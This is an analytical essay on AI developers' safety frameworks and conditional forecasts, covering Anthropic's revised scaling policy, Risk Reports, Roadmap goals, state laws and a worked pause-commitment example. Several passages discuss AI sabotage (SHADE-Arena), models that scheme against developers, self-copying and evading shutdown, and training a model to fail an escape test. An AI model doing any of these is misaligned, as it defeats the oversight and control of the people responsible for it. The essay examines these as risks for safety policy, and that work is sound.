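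Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic in 2023, says a voluntary pause was never one of his main goals for these policies. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards and to give regulators something to copy. METR's original proposal had included an exception for dangerous rivals. He would have expected a policy this new to change dramatically, and he wishes the first version had sounded less like a unilateral promise. He accepts that there is probably some truth in the claim that people made plans based on it, but he has seen surprisingly few specific examples. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, since this rewrite took a year of effort.

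The right to revise is a weak defence if a company can use it to remove any condition that becomes inconvenient. Habryka argues that such a company has not committed to pausing at all. The provisions about rivals are not a full defence either. They allowed Anthropic to loosen its safeguards when another developer was already being dangerous, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross a threshold first. Someone who read that exception in 2023 would not have concluded that the whole promise depended on other companies joining in.

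Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic "importantly broke promises" that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He still thinks the company was right to admit it early instead of quietly changing the policy just before releasing a model. He doesn't think Anthropic should pause just because it once said it would, but he thinks a company that is right to break a promise must still accept the consequences. He recalls that many people had believed Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, and that the company later denied having promised this. He now advises readers to treat its policies as statements of intent, and has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

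In the signalling example, the two sides disagree about the size of the penalty. If employees told outsiders that the policy was binding, readers in 2023 could reasonably have thought that Anthropic would face a penalty of 30 or more for abandoning it, and taken its signature as good evidence of concern. If the company's leaders expected to revise the policy freely, they expected a much smaller penalty, so the signature was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Someone who misjudges the penalty a sender expects will misread the signal, even if the sender meant no deception.

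The angry reaction in 2026 shows that Anthropic did face consequences for abandoning the pledge. But its next promise may be less convincing as a result, even if the company is sincere.

### When the law requires a framework

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar duty from January 2027. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must then give a framework to the EU's AI Office.

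These laws greatly increase the benefit of having a framework. Suppose going without one would cost a company 50 in fines and lost business. The unconcerned company would then publish a framework even if it expected that to cost 11.1. Since every large developer has to publish one, having a framework no longer shows anything about what a company believes. A recent update may not show much either, because the Future of Life Institute observes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

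A commitment's content can still be informative, because the laws leave most of it to the company. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 basically asks a developer to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The European code goes somewhat further. Its signatories agree to proceed only if a model's risks are acceptable, but each company decides what is acceptable. If a company promises an expensive safeguard that no law requires, readers can ask why it chose to.

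Such a promise may also be more credible than it was before California passed SB 53. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including when developers violate their own frameworks. That is small, at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law covers, though several violations could add up. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, the attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

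A company can also avoid the penalty by changing its framework before breaking it. Zhu explains that SB 53 allows this if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within thirty days. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions left out or only partly described 60 percent of material changes before the law took effect and 67 percent afterwards. These figures cover only three revisions before and five after, so they don't show that the law made disclosure worse, but there is no sign yet that it helped.

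A penalty for breaking promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A concerned company might install a safeguard but, on its lawyers' advice, leave it out of its framework so that a mistake wouldn't be a violation. If that happens often, readers will be able to infer more from a strict promise than they could when frameworks were voluntary, and less from the absence of one.

Readers also have to know which document to look in. Anthropic keeps its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy can show what it chooses to do beyond them. But Zhu found that in February 2026 the company moved its commitments on security audits from the policy to the compliance framework, and its announcement did not connect the two. Someone who read only the policy would have thought Anthropic had dropped the audits. The compliance framework has a changelog covering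 four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changes themselves.

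## What should be published alongside a commitment to show the beliefs behind it?

Few authors publish a forecast with the condition in an if-then commitment, so readers have to infer much of what the author believes. An author could state what they expect to happen and how their expectations would change if a model met the trigger.

Forecasters show such beliefs with three numbers: the chance that an event will happen by a certain date, the chance of catastrophe if it happens, and the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of some reassuring event at 20 percent. She would lower her forecast of catastrophe to 6.2 percent if the event happened and raise it to 29.7 percent if it didn't. These numbers are consistent, since 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

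### Looking for the questions that divide people

In April and May 2023, the institute used conditional forecasts to study why informed people disagree about AI risk. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The worried participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, or by others in the effective altruism community. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025.

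The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their forecasts of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

Their views changed little. The skeptics' median forecast went from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's from 25 to 20 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

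One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics mostly distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The worried group would be somewhat reassured if years of progress passed without one. This is encouraging for if-then commitments because both sides treated a typical trigger as evidence. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7, or roughly 5 percent.

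The two groups largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. The median skeptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88 percent. If only AI that powerful could cause the catastrophe, the skeptics' final forecasts imply a roughly 0.13 percent chance that it would do so if it arrived, and the worried group's imply roughly 23 percent. In the earlier inference model, this means they agreed about p but differed greatly about h. They also disagreed about speed. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

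Readers would learn much more from these numbers than from a policy. One skeptic wrote that there should be "no difference in the policy response" whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying is 1 percent or 25 percent. Someone who thinks this way could support the same commitment as a person whose forecast is many times higher.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for events that would significantly change their estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10 percent likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event had happened. The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimate of extinction risk would change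 if it did or didn't happen.

A question scored well if its answer would probably change a forecaster's mind a good deal, so a question about a shocking event that the forecaster thought almost impossible scored badly. On a scale where 100 percent means learning outright whether AI causes extinction, the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths that met with an ineffectual response, scored 6.34 percent. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.28 percent. Among questions with an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but this difference was not statistically significant.

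The ninefold figure is rough because only eight people judged the questions. They also made difficult forecasts very quickly, and as a group they were skeptical about AI risk. The interviewed experts seemed to care more about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI, while the superforecasters cared more about concrete harm. Nobody knows whether the forecasters will update as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking as answers arrive in 2030, which is sensible because people in the earlier experiments often departed from their plans.

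The questions also show how precise a trigger can be. The answer to one would be yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country froze assets affecting at least 1 percent of the population for over a year, or kept at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

People in the industry have started giving dated forecasts too. X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026) reported in May that Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a probability above 60 percent that AI would be capable of fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028. Like the AI Futures Project's forecasts, this one is about capability. To know how dangerous Clark thinks such AI would be, readers would also need a forecast of harm conditional on AI reaching that capability.

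### What a Risk Report contains

Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a statement of belief than its old policy was. Anthropic has to publish one every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. For each danger, Anthropic must describe how the harm could happen, what its tests found, which safeguards it has, and how much risk remains. It must also discuss whether it thinks a model has met a trigger, and explain why the benefits justify the risks. If it departs from the practices described in a report in any noteworthy way, the next report has to cover that.

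Anthropic may argue that its models add little to the danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. One requirement makes this belief easier to see. If Anthropic relies partly on this argument when industry-wide risk is high, it must compare its rivals' models and safeguards with its own and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

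Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, includes several conditional beliefs. Anthropic considered catastrophic sabotage very unlikely if AI could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what it did. Anthropic considered sabotage "highly plausible" if companies routinely gave AI the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Anthropic reported that some of its models already met the sabotage trigger, but that its argument for their safety was strong enough.

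Anthropic also listed observations that would undermine that argument. One was a new model scoring above 60 percent on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. Another was a setting where a model could do damage but fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of its behaviour. This list is one of the most useful parts of the document because it shows what Anthropic's confidence depends on. Anthropic's April risk report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a similar section.

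Readers can also see how Anthropic handled conflicting evidence. Anthropic would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher if Claude Opus 4.6 had scored below 0.6 on one set of research tasks, but the model scored 0.613. However, none of the 16 technical staff Anthropic surveyed thought it likely that better tools could enable the model to replace such a researcher within three months. Anthropic concluded that the model was not at that level and rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR objected in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

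The ratings are hard to use. Anthropic announced that Risk Reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but in February it rated the dangers in words, from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". In August it raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Readers can tell that the estimate rose, but not whether it rose by half or tenfold. People also mean different things by these words. A skeptic in the 2023 study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

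Anthropic gave no number for automated research because its staff had no consensus on one. It could publish the disagreement instead. It has already surveyed staff about what Claude can do, and it could use the same survey to ask them for the chance of a catastrophe within two years. The median and range would be more informative than a word everyone could accept, and readers would be less likely to attribute to the company a combination of beliefs that none of its staff holds. Anthropic also says it sometimes roughly estimates expected damage when choosing which dangers to prioritize. Publishing those estimates would help readers even if the margins of error were wide.

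The August report, at 186 pages, was more formal in places. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that Anthropic formalized its reasoning about misalignment more than its reasoning about weapons or automated research. By November, readers most needed help with the reasoning about automated research. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic sounded noticeably less sure in that section than before, because its best task-based tests had stopped distinguishing between models.

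Anthropic also disclosed in the report an internal model, apparently more powerful than its best public one, that it did not plan to release. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been skeptical of these documents but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to. His conclusion assumes that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst. Readers can't check this directly, though Anthropic must acknowledge each redaction and share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees.

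### What the Roadmap predicts

The Frontier Safety Roadmap covers Anthropic's plans for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Each goal has a target date, and Anthropic often states how confident it is of succeeding. Anthropic archives old versions of the roadmap, so readers can compare its stated confidence with what happened. The table draws on Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Stated confidence | Target | Result |
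|---|---|---|---|
| Finish an internal report on keeping customer data | High | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | High | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Match bug-bounty participants at finding jailbreaks | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | Done 6 October 2026 |
| Check training data against Claude's constitution, the document describing how Claude should behave | Moderate | 1 October 2026 | Ran the checks, which found nothing new, then stopped running them routinely |
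| Assess models' alignment and test those assessments thoroughly | High, but moderate for methods that examine a model's internal workings | 1 October 2026 | Used the internal methods, but tested the assessments less than intended |

The jailbreak result is the easiest to judge because the goal included a comparison. Anthropic's automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 cases, taking one or two days where the bounties had taken weeks or months. In the last row, Anthropic did well on the part it had been less sure of. It fell short in testing its assessments, which seems to belong to the part it had been highly confident about.

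Five results are too few to show whether "moderate" means 50 percent or 80. Anthropic also chooses the goals, can change them, and grades itself. It promises to try not to weaken goals merely because it can't achieve them. It delayed one phase of a security project from May to September to work on something else. It then reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", although it had not focused on the planned physical security controls. Mowshowitz's advice to treat Anthropic's policies as statements of intent seems to fit the Roadmap too.

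These confidence statements concern Anthropic's own projects. On the danger, Anthropic (2026) wrote in the Roadmap that it was "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that its AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The warning was useful, and Anthropic declared its automated-research trigger met even earlier, in November 2026. But "plausible" would have been just as defensible if nothing had happened until 2030.

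Anthropic also predicted that it would have met most of its Roadmap goals by the time its AI could do this. Three weeks before the November declaration, it had finished the jailbreak work and the security prototypes and published its policy proposals. It had not yet finished its systems for monitoring all critical AI development and for investigating attacks automatically, both due on 1 January 2027. In October it also set a January deadline to either publish a proposal for targeting the pace of AI development or explain why it had decided not to. It said it set this deadline because speed itself could become an important risk.

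### Plans that name what they depend on

Other developers have published some of the same information in different forms. In September 2026, OpenAI described the safeguards for Astra and what they had cost. Google published a broader safety plan in April 2025. In *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, Michael Dickens (2026) considers Google's plan the best from any leading company and counts at least eight conditions that must all hold for it to work.

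Google stated one of these beliefs itself, that AI would improve without sudden jumps. Dickens inferred others from the plan's proposals. Google or someone else must be able to tell which capabilities are dangerous, tests must reveal those capabilities, and there must be enough time to develop safeguards once the capabilities appear. Google also intends to use AI to help solve alignment, so AI capable of helping must not already be an existential threat, and the company must be willing to devote enough computing power to safety instead of more profitable uses.

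A plan that needs eight independent conditions to hold, each 90 percent likely, has only a 43 percent chance of working. Dickens therefore wants "breadth-first" plans, with several actions that depend on different conditions. Three independent actions, each with an even chance of working, give an 87.5 percent chance that at least one works. Real conditions are rarely independent, and Dickens acknowledges that their joint probability matters more than their number. He drafted the post soon after April 2025 and isn't sure that it describes companies' current plans.

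He thinks the broadest published plan is a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which considers four possible futures and how each might go well. They prefer building the ability to halt AI development and then halting it, which by his reading is the option that depends on the fewest conditions.

An if-then commitment shows what its author would treat as dangerous, while a plan of this kind shows what its author is counting on. If the plan includes a fallback, the author presumably thinks the first approach could fail. An author who gives no fallback may be confident or may have no better idea, and should say which and give a probability.

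*What's the short timeline plan* discusses a plan that works only if the first AI to significantly speed up alignment research is not "successfully scheming", meaning secretly working against its developers without getting caught. Google's plan depends on a similar condition. A reader who thinks such scheming is likely could agree with every trigger in a company's framework and still expect the company to fail.

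*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is a playbook for an imaginary developer called Magma. It is organized around outcomes that would end Magma's planning, such as AI taking over all its technical work or leading developers agreeing to a long pause. It isn't meant to be enforceable or to help a company justify its actions, and it warns that nobody could follow it exactly. A company might be more candid in such a document because it could change its mind without breaking a promise. But for the same reason, readers would learn less about what the company would do.

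### Rewriting "companies should pause training more capable models"

If Eva published this sentence and wanted readers to know what she believes, she might add the following. The numbers are invented.

| Addition | What Eva writes |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A model can copy itself to outside computers and keep running for a week while people try to shut it down |
| Test | An independent evaluator runs 20 controlled trials on each new leading model, and five successes meet the trigger |
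| Forecast | There is a 40 percent chance that a model will meet the trigger by the end of 2027 |
| Expected harm | Once a model meets it, the chance that AI kills 10 million people within two years is 2 percent with today's safeguards. It falls to 0.5 percent if all leading companies pause to add better ones, and to 1.8 percent if only one does |
| Response | All leading companies stop training more capable models for six months and build better monitoring and containment. The delay to medical research costs about 30,000 lives |
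| Evidence that would change this | The pause ends early if new monitoring stops 99 of 100 escape attempts. Eva drops the trigger if models that meet it spend a year in ordinary use without a serious escape |
| Who decides | The evaluator decides whether a model has met the trigger, and governments order and lift the pause |

The trigger shows that Eva fears losing control of AI, and that she would let companies keep training until a model can do this. She will lose some allies by stating it, including people who want a pause because of fraud or lost jobs and people who think the danger starts earlier. But both camps in the 2023 study would have treated her trigger as evidence.

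The test shows how much escape ability Eva will tolerate. A model that can escape 10 percent of the time has about a 4 percent chance of succeeding in at least five of 20 trials, while one that can escape 40 percent of the time has about a 95 percent chance. In exchange for this precision, Eva gives up the option of deciding later that a model didn't meet her condition. A developer could also train a model to fail the test.

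Her forecast gives the probability that conditional statements leave out. By 2028 everyone will know whether the event she forecast happened, which could embarrass her. But one outcome can't show whether 40 percent was a good estimate, so she would do better to give probabilities for several dates.

Eva's figures for harm show how dangerous she thinks the capability is and how much a pause would help. Because she gives the chance of catastrophe separately from its size, readers won't confuse her with someone who expects a less likely but larger disaster, as they could with Ana and Dana. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a 2024 proposal, would have companies base their thresholds on such numbers, for example a 1 in 10,000 yearly probability of harm before safeguards. Publishing the figures could hurt Eva politically, because 2 percent may sound too small to justify a pause. A company that published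 the same figure would be telling customers, regulators and courts that its product might kill millions.

Multiplying by 10 million gives 200,000 expected deaths without a pause, 50,000 if all the companies pause and 180,000 if only one does. So Eva thinks a joint pause would save 150,000 lives and a lone pause 20,000. Readers could not learn this view of competitors from "companies should pause", but publishing it gives any single company an excuse to carry on. Her estimate of 30,000 lives lost to delay is also awkward for a campaigner to publish, but it shows readers that she has considered those deaths and counts them the same as deaths in a catastrophe.

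Her list of evidence that would change her mind shows that she fears escapes because she thinks they would be hard to stop and likely to do damage. Companies will look for that evidence and may present weak versions of it. If the evidence does appear, she also has to accept a result she dislikes or explain publicly why she no longer accepts the standard she set.

Eva's choice of judges shows that she doesn't trust companies to decide for themselves. At Anthropic, by contrast, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision about a Risk Report, and an outside reviewer can publish objections but not overrule them. Eva also gives up some control, since the evaluator may disagree with her.

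This last choice also affects whether she should wait for the trigger at all. Suppose a pause today would reduce the risk as much as a later one. It would save an expected 60,000 lives (40 percent of 150,000) and lose 30,000, for a net gain of 30,000. Waiting would gain 48,000 (40 percent of 120,000), because companies would pause only if they needed to. But that assumes the evaluator notices in time and governments act. If Eva thinks there is more than a 37.5 percent chance that either fails to do so, pausing now would save more lives by her own estimates. She should publish that probability too, since someone who agreed with everything else in the table could still reject her conclusion because they have less faith in the test or in governments.
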